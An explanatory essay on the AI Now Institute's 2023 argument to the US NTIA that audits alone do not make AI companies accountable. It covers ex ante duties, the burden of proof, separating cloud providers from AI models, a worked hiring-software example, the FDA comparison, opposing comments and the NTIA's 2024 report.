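# The AI Now Institute's 2023 comment to the NTIA: why audits alone do not make AI companies accountable

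## What the NTIA asked in 2023, and who answered

AI accountability means making the companies that build and use artificial intelligence answer for the risks and harms of their systems. In April 2023 a US government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), asked the public how to achieve this. It framed its questions around audits, which check an AI system, or the company behind it, against stated claims or criteria. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group that studies the power of large technology companies, argued that audits should not be the main answer. It wanted companies to have legal duties before they release a system and to bear the burden of proof, and it wanted limits on concentration in the industry.

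Legislators were already writing audits into law, and the NTIA mentioned three examples in its request. New York City had passed a law requiring bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. The European Union's Digital Services Act required audits of very large online platforms, and a draft EU law on AI would require some high-risk systems to pass an assessment before use.

### The agency and its powers

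The NTIA belongs to the Department of Commerce and advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. By its own description, most of its work concerns broadband access and the use of radio spectrum (NTIA, 2023). It does not regulate AI companies, and it cannot license a model, fine a developer or order an audit. Its 2023 request for comments was to lead to a report, whereas a regulator's request often leads to a binding rule. Congress or another agency would have to carry out most of what the report might recommend.

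Two federal documents already described qualities an AI system should have, such as safety, fairness, privacy and explainability. The White House had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, had followed in January 2023 with a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The documents left open how a customer, a regulator or a rejected job applicant could know that a given system had these qualities. The NTIA's inquiry was mainly about evidence of this kind, which it calls "assurance".

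### Thirty-four questions

The NTIA published its request in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, on 13 April 2023, with a deadline of 12 June. The 34 questions fall into six groups: the aims of accountability, existing models, the systems and companies to examine, records and transparency, barriers, and government policy. The NTIA first asked about the purpose of accountability mechanisms "such as certifications, audits, and assessments", and many of its other questions were about how to do these things well. It asked how often audits should take place and at what stage of a system's life, what they cost and who should pay, what records developers should keep, and whether trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements are barriers.

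Much of this was modeled on the financial audit. In a press release of 16 June, the NTIA wrote that financial audits create trust in a business's financial statements, and that similar mechanisms could help show that an AI system does what its makers intend without doing harm. According to the Benton Institute's *NTIA wants ‘the whole lifecycle of accountability’ to assess AI systems*, Alan Davidson, then head of the agency, drew the same comparison and said "there is going to be a role to play for audits".

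Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2023) explained in its reply how financial audits work. A standard-setting body first decides how to assess a company's disclosures. An independent, certified firm then checks the company's internal controls and reported figures against those standards. This gives investors some assurance that the information is reliable, and public trust in the capital markets depends partly on that assurance. The Princeton researchers suggested that the NTIA support a standard-setting organisation for AI, which would have to decide what an AI audit is for, what information it needs and which measurements are useful.

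That proposal shows how much of the financial model AI lacked in 2023. An accountant can check a balance sheet against shared accounting principles. Nobody had an equivalent for "fair" or "explainable", and the NTIA conceded that a consensus standard might be impossible for some of these qualities. It compared financial auditing, where practices are fairly uniform, with the checking of companies' environmental and social claims, where standards vary widely. It expected AI accountability to be a mixture of the two, at least in the near term. Public companies in the United States are also legally required to publish audited accounts and face penalties for false ones, whereas AI audits in most sectors had no comparable body of law to support them.

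In its request for comment, the NTIA wrote that real accountability requires holding organisations responsible for their decisions, and it warned that an audit with too narrow a scope can create a "false sense" of assurance. It asked whether accountability practices can achieve much without legal standards and enforceable limits on risk, and whether the lack of a federal AI law was itself a barrier. It also acknowledged that in some settings the right course is not to use AI at all. Critics of audits could raise their objections in response to these points, though they were a small part of a long request.

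### The terms, on one example

The Princeton researchers observed that people in the field used "audit" and "impact assessment" without much agreement on what either involves, and the NTIA asked commenters for better definitions. To see how the terms differ, suppose a software company sells a program that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, and an employer interviews only those near the top.

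An **audit** of this program tests it against a criterion, such as the four-fifths rule from US employment law. Under this rule, if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the rate for the most successful group, agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of discriminatory effect. Say that 200 men and 200 women apply, and the program shortlists 60 of the men and 42 of the women. The rates are 30% and 21%, and 21 divided by 30 is 0.70, which is below 0.80, so the program fails the test. The precedents in the Federal Register notice include a 2021 audit in which Christo Wilson and colleagues checked the claim that a hiring tool satisfied this rule.

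Audits differ in who carries them out. In a first-party audit, the software company's own staff run the test. In a second-party audit, a contractor hired by the company runs it. In a third-party audit, an independent outsider, such as a university team, runs it. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), which the NTIA produced from the consultation, describes all three types but reserves the word "audit" for independent evaluations. The 2023 request had also used the word for internal reviews.

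Apart from their independence, auditors differ in how much access they have. An outsider with no help from the company can run a "black box" audit by submitting invented job applications and seeing how they rank. If the company cooperates, the outsider might also inspect the model and the data behind it, which is called a "white box" audit. Either way, data may be missing. The NTIA gave the example of hiring software, where a newly built tool has no track record to examine, the vendor may hold data that the employer under audit lacks, and the vendor may have deliberately collected little data to protect privacy. If the program was trained on the employer's past hiring decisions, the auditor also has to decide whose data and whose choices to examine.

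An **impact assessment** is a structured account of the harms a system may cause and how its makers or users will reduce them. For the ranking program, it might identify applicants with career breaks as a group at risk, estimate how far the program marks them down, and commit the employer to having a person read their applications. The Princeton group uses the term for assessments done after a system goes into use and calls earlier ones risk assessments. Other writers use the two terms interchangeably, and the distinction does not affect most of the argument over accountability.

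A **certification** is a formal statement that a system meets specified requirements. The employer who buys the program may never read an audit, but it can look for a certificate. The certificate's usefulness depends on those requirements. On fitness for purpose, the Princeton researchers argued that many tools make decisions about people based on unreliable science, which a test for bias alone will not reveal. The ranking program could shortlist men and women at identical rates and still be no better than chance at finding people who can do the job. The NTIA cited a 2022 audit by Alene Rhea and colleagues, which found that personality tests used in automated hiring could not count as valid.

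An **ex ante obligation** is a legal duty that a company must meet before it releases or uses a system. A law of this kind might forbid the sale of the ranking program until the company had shown a regulator that it predicts job performance and does not discriminate. The company might well commission an audit to show this. If the audit's result was 0.70, the law would keep the program off the market. With an audit alone, the company's response to that result would depend on its own conscience, its customers, or some other law. Goodman calls disclosures and evaluations "accountability inputs" because they produce accountability only when consequences follow.

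### Who answered

Four days after the deadline, the agency reported roughly 1,447 written comments. Goodman puts the final tally at over 1,440 unique comments and says an NTIA employee read every one. About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves. About 175 came from organisations or people writing in an institutional capacity, and that group split as follows (counts are calculated from the percentages).

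| Type of organisation | Share of the 175 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, including trade associations | 48% | 84 |
| Nonprofit advocacy groups | 37% | 65 |
| Academic and other research bodies | 15% | 26 |

Industry was the largest bloc, at just under half. It included developers whose models were at issue, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic. It also included the accounting firms PricewaterhouseCoopers and Ernst & Young, which sell financial audits and might reasonably expect to sell AI audits too. Respondents from outside industry included the labour federation AFL-CIO and the research institute Data & Society. More than 90% of the organisations raised data protection and privacy.

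Around 47% of the individual comments, or nearly 600, expressed alarm that developers were training generative AI on copyrighted work without consent, payment or credit. Other commenters feared malicious use, or doubted the credibility of the people building AI and making policy for it. Goodman's report leaves copyright largely to the agencies that handle it. Because most individual comments were not about audits, the total of 1,440 comments is a poor measure of public opinion on them. To follow the debate over audits, one has to read the 175 institutional replies and what the same organisations published elsewhere.

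### AI Now and the frame of the request

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded AI Now at New York University in 2017. In an early mission statement, preserved on LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people and organisations, the institute itself called for new ways to "measure, audit, analyze, and improve" AI systems.

The AI Now Institute then shifted its focus towards the industry. In 2021 several of its members joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, to advise the chair's office on AI. According to the institute, they were in their last month there when ChatGPT came out. The institute says it has been independent since mid-2022 and takes no money from corporate donors; foundations fund its work. In 2023 Amba Kak was its executive director and Sarah Myers West its managing director. According to TIME, Kak believed in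 spring 2023 that AI would consolidate Silicon Valley's power in a few firms rather than disrupt it, because advanced AI depends on data and computing power that only a handful of companies control.

To people who held that view, the NTIA's request had a conspicuous gap, because none of its 34 questions is about market concentration. The closest, the seventh, is about whether accountability mechanisms might hurt the competitiveness of US developers, which is a concern about burdening the industry. While the NTIA was still taking comments, Myers West (2023) made a similar complaint about the administration's research strategy, writing in *The White House AI R&D Strategy Offers a Good Start* that it largely missed the role of industry concentration. Some commenters raised the subject with the NTIA unprompted, and Goodman's list of the harms they described includes "undue concentration of power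 and economic benefits".

Conner, Shahi and colleagues (2023), writing for the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, told the NTIA that its request "focuses heavily" on certifications, audits and assessments, and that these would not be enough alone. In support they quoted an AI Now report by Kak and Myers West, *2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power*, which Smith, an editor at the website AIhub, dates to 11 April 2023, two days before the request came out. AI Now's objection was therefore already in print, and it reached the agency's docket at least through the think tank's filing. AI Now's index of publications lists no June 2023 comment. Goodman cites the institute for a framework that it issued that August with two advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. AI Now's case can be read in the April report and the August framework.

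## AI Now's case: duties before release, proof from companies, limits on concentration

AI Now set out its objections to audits in a chapter on algorithmic accountability in its April 2023 landscape report. Its remedies are partly in that report's introduction and partly in the joint August framework, Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023). The AI Now Institute's *Publications* index lists only one comment from June 2023, dated ten days after the NTIA's deadline. That comment is about computational power and is not part of the NTIA's docket, NTIA-2023-0005.

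In the April chapter, the AI Now Institute treats audits, impact assessments and laws that give researchers access to company data as a single policy package. All of them respond to the difficulty of seeing into an AI system from outside. They require somebody to inspect, document or disclose something, but they don't define what a company is forbidden to do. The institute prefers "bright-line" rules, which are fixed prohibitions or limits that leave little room to dispute whether a company has broken them.

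### The objections to audits

An auditor has to know what counts as a failure, and in 2023 people rarely agreed on that. The AI Now Institute's example is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to audit for "systemic risks to fundamental rights". An auditor could read that phrase broadly and examine nearly everything a platform does, or read it narrowly and pick the issues least threatening to the company. Deloitte, the accounting firm, had already proposed applying its own methods, since the law specified none. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, said she would never audit Facebook because its harms were too diffuse to fit any template.

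The institute is more favourable to inspections by regulators. Australia's competition authority examined the algorithms of the travel site Trivago to see whether the company had broken a specific legal standard. Regulators can also weigh the software alongside other evidence, such as testimony from executives. So the institute's complaint is about examining software without a legal question to answer. That complaint is strongest for sprawling platforms and weaker for hiring software, where US employment law already provides a rough test.

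Even where a test exists, it may measure the wrong thing. Most industry work on auditing tries to express the fairness of a system's decisions as a number and then improve that number. The institute cites several criticisms of this approach from earlier research. The tests take place in laboratory-like conditions rather than in the offices and police stations where people use the systems. The training data come from unequal institutions, so collecting more data does not remove the inequality. Choosing a metric is a value judgement, and expressing the result as a number hides that judgement. Testers also have to sort people into racial and other groups as if the boundaries were natural. The institute considers human review of the decisions a weak safeguard too, because reviewers tend to defer to the software and managers can use the review to evade responsibility.

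NIST had accepted much of this by January 2023, when it advised organisations in a voluntary framework to consider a system's social setting as well as its technical performance. AI Now called this a pivotal shift but doubted that it would alter practice, because a voluntary framework gives developers no reason to make product changes that conflict with their firm's business goals. It also quoted a more basic question from the researchers Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald: "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?" An audit can measure how often predictive policing software errs, but the public still has to decide whether the police should have it.

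Independent outsiders have produced the best-known audits. The AI Now Institute credits *Gender Shades*, a 2018 project on facial analysis software, and ProPublica's 2016 investigation of risk scores in criminal sentencing with spurring public campaigns. But it worries that if such work became the main safeguard, journalists, academics and the communities already harmed would have to use their small budgets to find the problems in very rich companies' products. Conner and colleagues told the NTIA, quoting AI Now, that audits put the main burden "on those with the fewest resources". Involving the affected communities, a common proposal for improving audits, would ask still more of them.

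Companies can also influence what auditors find, most directly in first- and second-party audits. Microsoft, Google, IBM and other large firms had publicised their own auditing tools or programmes. Internal teams are easy to remove. Twitter cut its ethics and accountability team after Elon Musk took over, and Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team in March 2023. Outsiders may depend on the company for access. In August 2021, Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook. The institute thinks legal rights of access are needed but expects companies to exploit the conditions attached. The Digital Services Act, for instance, requires researchers to belong to an academic institution, which may exclude journalists and campaigners.

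AI Now's conclusion depends most on the political claim that audits take up attention legislators might otherwise give to stronger measures. The institute cites Washington state, where Microsoft supported a facial recognition law that required audits and consultation, while many advocates had wanted a ban on police use. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing in 2022 that it was "premature to get into prescriptive regulation" and that business supported voluntary frameworks like NIST's. This is decent evidence that companies prefer audits to bans, but it does not establish that Washington's legislators would otherwise have passed a ban, though one was plausible, since several US cities had banned facial recognition. The institute also grants that ideally transparency measures would exist alongside clear standards and prohibitions. It objects to audits as the *primary*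 response, and a reader who thinks legislators can pursue both audits and stronger measures will find this part of the case less persuasive.

### Bans and conditions of release

The simplest ex ante obligation is a ban. Accountable Tech and its partners would prohibit emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring, remote biometric identification (including facial recognition in public places), and the fully automated hiring, firing and management of workers. They would also ban the use of biometric data in hiring. No test result could make these practices lawful, so a regulator would only have to show that a company engaged in one. The groups did not set penalties or say which agency would enforce each ban, but they praised the Federal Trade Commission for making companies delete algorithms trained on improperly obtained data, which they considered a real deterrent.

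Before releasing a large-scale model or automated decision system outside the banned list, a developer would have to document how it looked for foreseeable harms and how it proposes to reduce them. It would also have to show that it complies with the law and that the system works as advertised. A regulator could demand further tests or changes before approving the system's release, and a public version of the documents would then go into a federal database. The evidence required would depend on the product and the company's place in the supply chain, since a tool for detecting disease, a program for screening job applicants and a general-purpose language model carry different risks.

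After release, companies would carry out yearly civil rights and privacy impact assessments and undergo independent audits by third parties with full access to the system and its data. They would also have to handle complaints, report serious risks quickly and tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The three groups rejected regimes that rely primarily on auditing, especially by insiders and contractors, but they wanted audits of companies that had already met a duty before release.

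### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing or inconclusive. A US company can usually release an AI product without any standard evaluation, and the product stays on sale if nobody can show harm. If the company had to show that the product was not harmful, a lack of evidence would keep it off the market.

In April 2023 the AI Now Institute compared AI companies with large financial firms, whose actions have diffuse effects that are hard to predict. After repeated financial crises, there is wide agreement that these firms should demonstrate how they are containing the risks. The institute would apply the same principle to employers that manage workers with software, and to merging companies, which would have to show that their deal does not harm competition.

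The August framework demands that companies prove their systems "are not harmful." Taken literally, this is impossible, because no finite set of tests can rule out every harm. The groups' description of drug approval suggests a more workable standard, in which the manufacturer tests for all foreseeable risks and shows that the benefits outweigh them. About one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials is approved. Accountable Tech and its partners wrote that AI rules would have to move faster and be more flexible than drug approval, and they did not specify how much proof would be enough.

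### Separating the cloud from the models

AI start-ups usually rent computing power from large technology companies, whose own AI products they may be competing with. The AI Now Institute called these start-ups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". It cited Microsoft's threat in March 2023 to restrict Bing search data for customers building potential rivals to its AI products.

Accountable Tech and its partners would therefore bar dominant cloud providers from owning, or having a beneficial interest in, large-scale commercial AI. They name Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so each would presumably have to give up either its cloud business or its large AI products. The groups cite similar earlier separations in railways, banking and telecommunications. They would also stop powerful platforms from favouring their own AI products and using business customers' private data to compete with those customers.

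A company that kept both businesses would break the law even if all its models were harmless. The framework contains no timetable for the sales, no threshold for "dominant" and no procedure for a company that refuses. AI Now also wanted competition agencies to act earlier on mergers and block deals that would add to a large firm's data advantage. The three groups also presented separation as a safety measure, because they believed the cloud companies were rushing out unsafe products to be first. They offered no evidence that independent AI companies would be more patient.

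### One hiring program under both regimes

The program described earlier, which ranks job applicants, shortlists 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women. Suppose the law requires only a yearly audit, by a contractor that the vendor chooses. The vendor starts selling the program in January, and fifty employers with the same numbers of applicants use it during the year. In December the auditor reports that the program shortlists women at 0.70 times the rate for men. At the men's rate, each employer would have shortlisted 18 more women, so by then 900 women have missed an interview.

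The audit law requires nothing more of the vendor. A rejected applicant could sue under existing discrimination law if she learned about the program and could obtain the figures. The vendor can easily fix the ratio by moving six more women above the line at each employer. Then 48 out of 200, or 24%, reach the shortlist, and 24 divided by 30 is exactly 0.80. The program passes the next audit even though nobody has checked whether a high ranking predicts good work.

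Under AI Now's rules, the argument would take place before January and would begin with whether the program is legal at all. In April 2023 the institute said automated hiring should be off limits. The August framework bans it only when it is "fully automated", and lists applicant screening among the systems that would need proof before deployment. In this case people conduct the interviews, but nobody reads the applications at the bottom of the ranking, so those rejections are automatic. An employer might escape the ban by having a manager click through the rejected files, though judging by the institute's own criticism of human review, the manager would mostly agree with the software. A version that read emotions from applicants' faces in video interviews would be an easier case, since the framework bans both emotion recognition and the use of biometric data in hiring.

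If the program is not banned, the vendor has to produce evidence. A ratio of 0.70 would presumably delay approval, and 0.80 would not be enough, because the vendor must also show that the program finds people who can do the job. This is hard to show because an employer learns how well people work only by hiring them. In a proper trial, some employers would have to hire without regard to the ranking and later compare performance with the scores. This could take a year, during which the vendor could not sell the program. If the results were unclear, the program would stay off the market, even if it was fairer than the managers it would have replaced.

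After approval, applicants would know that the program ranks them, the public could read the documentation, and an independent auditor would examine the program every year. Separating cloud companies from AI companies might change which company the vendor rents a language model from, and on what terms, but it would not affect the 0.70.

### The comparison with medicines

The three groups used drug approval as their model, and a year later AI Now examined the comparison in detail in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). This study of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grew out of a workshop with former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists. In it, the institute focuses more on how the FDA gets companies to comply and produce evidence, and takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency.

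Congress required drug makers to prove safety before marketing in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people. It added proof of efficacy in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. The AI Now Institute argues that most of the FDA's power comes from this control over which drugs reach the market. A company cannot sell a new drug without approval, whereas a large technology firm can treat a fine as a budget item. The FDA can still monitor drugs and seek recalls after approval, but the institute judged its powers and record there to be much weaker. The FDA comparison is a better argument for duties before release than anything in the 2023 documents, because it explains why the timing changes a company's behaviour.

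Amy Kapczynski, who advised the study, has written that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The FDA and the manufacturer agree on "end points", the measures used to judge whether a trial has succeeded. They sometimes accept a quicker substitute, such as a smaller tumour in place of long-term remission. For the hiring program, an end point might be supervisors' ratings after six months. The institute contrasts this with red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Companies choose the measures for that exercise, and it does not show that the product works.

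End points could also avoid the vague benchmarks that AI Now criticized in audits, because a regulator and a developer could agree on a measure for each use without waiting for a general standard. But an auditor could use the same measure, so the objection applies more to badly specified audits than to auditing itself.

In the same study, the AI Now Institute conceded that approval, though suited to particular applications, fits general-purpose models poorly because nobody can list all their uses in advance. For these models it suggested drawing on financial regulation's treatment of systemic risk, with documentation of the model and its training data as a minimum. This was a retreat from the August 2023 framework, which had offered drug approval as a guide for large-scale models as well. Evidence from before release can also go out of date, because developers constantly update AI systems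 and the data flowing through them change, whereas a drug stays the same.

AI also lacks an obvious point at which a regulator could block a product. The FDA controls the marketing of drugs to physicians, but AI products reach customers by many routes, and the institute warned that a rule triggered by marketing could face free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. The buyer of an AI system is often not the person it affects. An employer may be happy with software that treats job applicants badly, so a regulator would have to ask who benefits from the product before weighing its benefits against its risks.

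Approval is also expensive. The FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024, about 17 times the $430 million that the Federal Trade Commission had in 2023. Fees from drug companies pay for part of the FDA's reviews, which the institute thought gives the industry leverage over its regulator. The institute also called the FDA a clear example of how regulatory hurdles hinder competition. Microsoft can afford a year of trials more easily than a start-up can, so the duties before release that AI Now proposes could add to the concentration that its structural remedies are supposed to reduce.

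By July 2024 the institute considered premarket enforcement of any kind a distant prospect in the United States, because of a divided Congress, a lack of political will and recent Supreme Court decisions that could restrict agencies. Its later public statements dealt with market power and the industry's ties to government. In December 2024 its associate director, Kate Brennan, took part in a discussion of remedies for Google's search monopoly. In June 2025, according to Fortune, the institute published a report accusing AI companies of using government subsidies and public contracts to reduce their financial risk, and warned that AI "isn’t just being used by us, it’s being used on us". About a week earlier Kak had rejected Representative Jay Obernolte's complaint, reported by The Intercept, that state AI laws formed a daunting patchwork. Kak said the most sweeping of these laws, in California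 and Colorado, mostly required transparency about when companies use AI. That is much less than the proof before release that the institute had wanted in 2023.

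## The case for audits, the case against mandates, and the NTIA's answer

Many of the organisations that answered the NTIA distrusted voluntary audits as much as AI Now did, but concluded that the government should make audits compulsory and supply what auditors lacked. Others thought that existing laws were sufficient and that compulsory audits would be expensive and premature. The NTIA's March 2024 report drew on the views of both groups and of AI Now.

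### Audits as a source of information

GovAI's *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy* discusses foundation models, which are large models that developers train once and then adapt to many uses. (GovAI studies the governance of AI. The submission gives its authors' views rather than the organisation's.) It argues that decisions about these models should be accountable to the public interest, and that audits can give policymakers the additional information they need to govern them.

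The GovAI researchers conceded that few people could audit a foundation model, that outsiders often lacked access, and that nobody had established criteria or methods. AI Now saw gaps like these as reasons not to rely on audits, whereas the GovAI researchers wanted to fill them. They proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities, truthfulness and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Auditors would run fixed benchmarks and try to provoke harmful behaviour, and they would need strong incentives to find flaws rather than "tick boxes". According to Goodman, the submission also recommended compulsory third-party audits of foundation models and their developers' governance, before and after release. That requirement is already close to an ex ante obligation.

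Data & Society also wanted a mandatory framework. It described existing practices for documenting AI systems as "scattered, and wholly unsynchronized", and Goodman's examples support this. Meta listed the sources of the training data for its first LLaMA model and showed that 67% of the data came from a single collection of web pages. A few months later, it said only that LLaMA 2 was trained on a "new mix" of publicly available data. OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size or how it had assembled the training data. A buyer comparing these models could not tell whether information was missing because the models differed technically or because an executive had decided to withhold it. Data & Society expected auditors to have conflicts of interest and suggested finding other ways to fund their work.

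The AI Policy and Governance Working Group, a panel of researchers and policy specialists, had the most practical proposals. According to Goodman, the government would issue credentials to auditors, require companies to give them access, and protect those who act in good faith from lawsuits and retaliation. An agency buying an AI tool could hire an independent evaluator at the same time. Audit reports would go into a public registry. Alternatively, auditors could report to regulators, as in environmental auditing, or companies could have a deadline for responding to an auditor's recommendations.

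Audits can also help people use existing laws. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the NTIA that people harmed by an AI system may not know that anyone used one, and may lack the evidence even to open a discrimination case. If the law required the vendor in the hiring example to publish its ratio of 0.70, the rejected applicant, who has this problem, could take that figure to a lawyer. The audit could then lead to a lawsuit even though the audit law imposed no penalty. This is a good reply to AI Now's complaint that audits only describe problems. But the lawsuit would begin after 900 women had missed an interview, and it would depend on one of them being willing to sue.

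### Existing law and the cost of a mandate

Opponents of compulsory audits could point out that federal agencies already considered automated systems subject to existing law. The FTC, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said so in a joint statement in April 2023. The FTC had already acted against the sellers of an app that claimed to detect skin cancer from phone photographs, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had said that lenders must explain why they refused credit even when an algorithm was involved.

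The International Center for Law and Economics, a research group, therefore recommended studying how AI interacts with each part of existing law instead of building a single framework. The HR Policy Association wrote that employers' use of technology was already extensively regulated. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wrote in a comment quoted by Goodman that regulators should concentrate on the "operators" who deploy algorithms, because operators make the decisions that matter most to society. For example, the same language model can write poems or reject job applicants, and only the second use raises a question of employment law.

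That reasoning has a practical weakness in the hiring example, where fifty employers use the same program. Each would have to investigate a product it did not build, probably without seeing the training data, while an auditor could examine the vendor once. The NTIA concluded that developers and deployers should both be accountable, since each has information the other lacks.

The US Chamber of Commerce favoured voluntary measures, and its technology centre estimated that an audit costs "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, listed the expenses as technical, legal and social expertise, data creation and labelling, and computing power. The HR Policy Association opposed compulsory third-party audits in employment for the time being. It argued that no mature standard for bias existed, and that audits could be burdensome, threaten intellectual property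 and deepen mistrust of the software. TechNet, a trade group, also considered a mandate premature.

BSA, the software industry's trade association, warned that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish their internal assessments. This is plausible, and a reason to keep some internal work confidential, but it is a stronger argument against publication than against outside audits. BSA also supported mandatory impact assessments for high-risk systems, so the industry did not uniformly oppose mandates.

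Some of these commenters expected the market to provide much of the incentive for audits. Goodman saw some promise in this and cited Energy Star, the voluntary US label for energy-efficient appliances, which about 1,700 manufacturers use. But a household that buys an efficient refrigerator saves on its own electricity bill, whereas an employer does not bear the loss when hiring software wrongly rejects someone. One commenter, Farley, expected market incentives to favour lax audits, if they had any effect at all.

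The argument from existing law is strong on what companies may not do, but weak on how anybody would catch violations. In their joint statement, the four agencies also wrote that many automated systems are "black boxes", which makes it hard to know whether they are fair. Enforcing those laws would require much of the information that compulsory audits are meant to produce. The objection about cost is harder to dismiss. The Certification Working Group replied that audits are cheap compared with developing an AI system. That is surely true of a large language model, but may not be of a small company's hiring program.

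### Whether strict rules protect large companies

Several commenters used the point about cost to argue against rules like AI Now's. Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, told the NTIA that compulsory certification would probably create a "regulatory moat" around established companies. Generally Intelligent, an AI start-up, thought that licences would make it much harder for new companies to build AI systems and that other policies could achieve the same goals. The International Center for Law and Economics said that a licensing requirement could delay corrections to products already in use.

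Large companies' support for licensing gave these warnings some credibility. OpenAI told the NTIA that it favoured licences for future foundation models more capable than those already shown to be safe, although it preferred voluntary commitments on matters like testing before release. Microsoft proposed licences with advance notice of large training runs and several checkpoints along the way. Both companies could afford to comply, so start-ups had reason to be suspicious of their support, though it does not prove that licences would be useless.

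AI Now and its partners made the same criticism of audits. They wrote in their August framework, which Goodman quotes in footnote 50, that complex regimes relying primarily on auditing tend to "further empower industry leaders, overburden small businesses" and weaken enforcement. They gave no figures in that passage, but other parts of the NTIA's report suggest how audits could have these effects. Industry dominates the bodies that write technical standards. The agency calculated that buying the standards mentioned in the comments would cost more than $1,700, and at least one draft was closed to outsiders. The Center for Democracy and Technology also warned that companies may avoid hiring rigorous auditors. The biggest clients presumably have the most influence over the auditors they pay.

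AI Now is right that a flat requirement to buy audits favours large companies, but its own proposal, approval before release, would favour them more. Suppose an audit costs $300,000. That is 10% of annual revenue for a vendor with sales of $3 million, and 0.01% for a company with sales of $3 billion. Under AI Now's proposal, the small vendor would also have to pay for evidence, and would have to wait for approval before selling anything. If a trial took a year, the vendor could lose $3 million in sales, ten times the price of the audit, while the large company could keep selling its other products.

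AI Now's structural remedies do not remove this difficulty. Forcing cloud companies to give up their AI models might get the vendor better terms for computing power, but the vendor would still have to pay for the trial. The outright bans fare better, because a company can obey a ban on emotion recognition without hiring an auditor or running a trial. A start-up whose only product is emotion recognition would close, but its larger rivals would have no advantage in complying with the ban.

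Another way to limit the damage is to vary the duties with the risk. Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues opposed compulsory licences for developing AI, but suggested borrowing the risk classes that the FDA uses for medical devices. Most devices in the lowest class are exempt from review before sale, most in the middle class require a notification that the FDA reviews, and most in the highest require approval. Goodman thought the notification process could be instructive for AI systems of limited risk, but warned that it might slow development. Risk classes would spare a small company with a harmless product, but not the hiring vendor, whose product is high-risk however small the company is. Public test data or a subsidised trial would help that vendor more.

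The NTIA left the question open. It judged it impractical to certify every AI system, and concluded that the benefits of requiring proof before release had to be weighed against the need to keep the AI market easy to enter.

### The report of March 2024

Goodman, the report's principal author, had coined the term "audit-washing" in a 2023 article with Julia Trehu. It means using weak audit criteria to misrepresent an AI system's characteristics, performance or risks. She organised the report around an "accountability chain" with three links. In the hiring example, the vendor would document its program and give an evaluator access to it, the evaluator would test the program, and a court, a regulator or a customer would act on the result.

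The report distinguishes between checking a company's claims and testing a system against outside criteria. Checking claims is easier, because the answer is more often a plain yes or no and consumer protection law already provides remedies for false advertising. If the hiring vendor advertised that its program predicts job performance, an auditor could ask for the evidence before anyone agreed on a definition of fairness. Goodman recommended that every audit at least be able to evaluate claims about fitness for purpose, performance, processes and controls. This would fill part of the gap left by the four-fifths test, which a useless program can pass. A vendor could still pass an audit of its claims by promising very little, so she wanted audits to apply substantive criteria as well, whatever the company had claimed.

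The NTIA made eight recommendations to the federal government.

| Group | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Guidance | 1. Create guidelines for audits and auditors |
| Guidance | 2. Improve standard disclosures, for example with "nutrition labels" for AI systems |
| Guidance | 3. Advise on how liability rules apply to AI, and supplement them where needed |
| Support | 4. Invest in people and tools, including test data, computing power and government experts |
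| Support | 5. Fund research on testing, on access for evaluators and on tracing AI-generated content |
| Requirements | 6. Require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk models and systems, as needed |
| Requirements | 7. Strengthen central capacity, which could include registries of high-risk uses, incidents and audits |
| Requirements | 8. Require government suppliers, contractors and grantees to adopt sound AI governance |

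The sixth recommendation came closest to AI Now's position. The NTIA wanted independent evaluation or certification to be mandatory for high-risk systems in "some circumstances", and for some systems both before release and on a continuing basis. To identify high-risk systems, it pointed to draft guidance from the White House budget office, which listed uses presumed to affect people's rights or safety. Some agencies could require this under their existing powers, while others would need new powers. The wording left agencies wide discretion, but the NTIA had rejected the view that voluntary practices would be enough. It suggested reducing the cost of mandatory audits by sharing standards, building on companies' internal reviews and letting auditors ask specific questions without obtaining all the underlying data.

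### What the NTIA took from AI Now

In the five chapters before the recommendations, Goodman cites AI Now three times, always for the August framework and never for a comment of its own to the agency. The most sympathetic citation concerns the burden of proof. She writes that companies should be responsible for proving that their systems "perform as claimed and in a trustworthy manner", then quotes the framework's stricter demand that they prove their products are not harmful.

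The other two citations are more selective. Footnote 50 lists the framework among the comments in favour of mandatory accountability measures, alongside one from PricewaterhouseCoopers, which wanted companies to disclose any third-party assurance or say that they had none. Later, Goodman quotes the framework's attack on voluntary compliance to support compulsory independent evaluations. AI Now and its partners did want compulsory duties, but the same passage also criticises regimes that rely primarily on auditing, and the NTIA had put independent evaluation at the centre of its accountability chain.

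The NTIA accepted several of AI Now's reasons for distrusting audits. It acknowledged that clients can "capture" the auditors they pay. It also wrote that technical standards cannot determine how much risk is acceptable, and that separate legal requirements must set the norms and compel companies to follow them. To counter capture, it called for federal support for independent auditors and enough government expertise to check their work. But it recognised that strict rules on independence would shrink an already small supply of auditors and could raise their prices.

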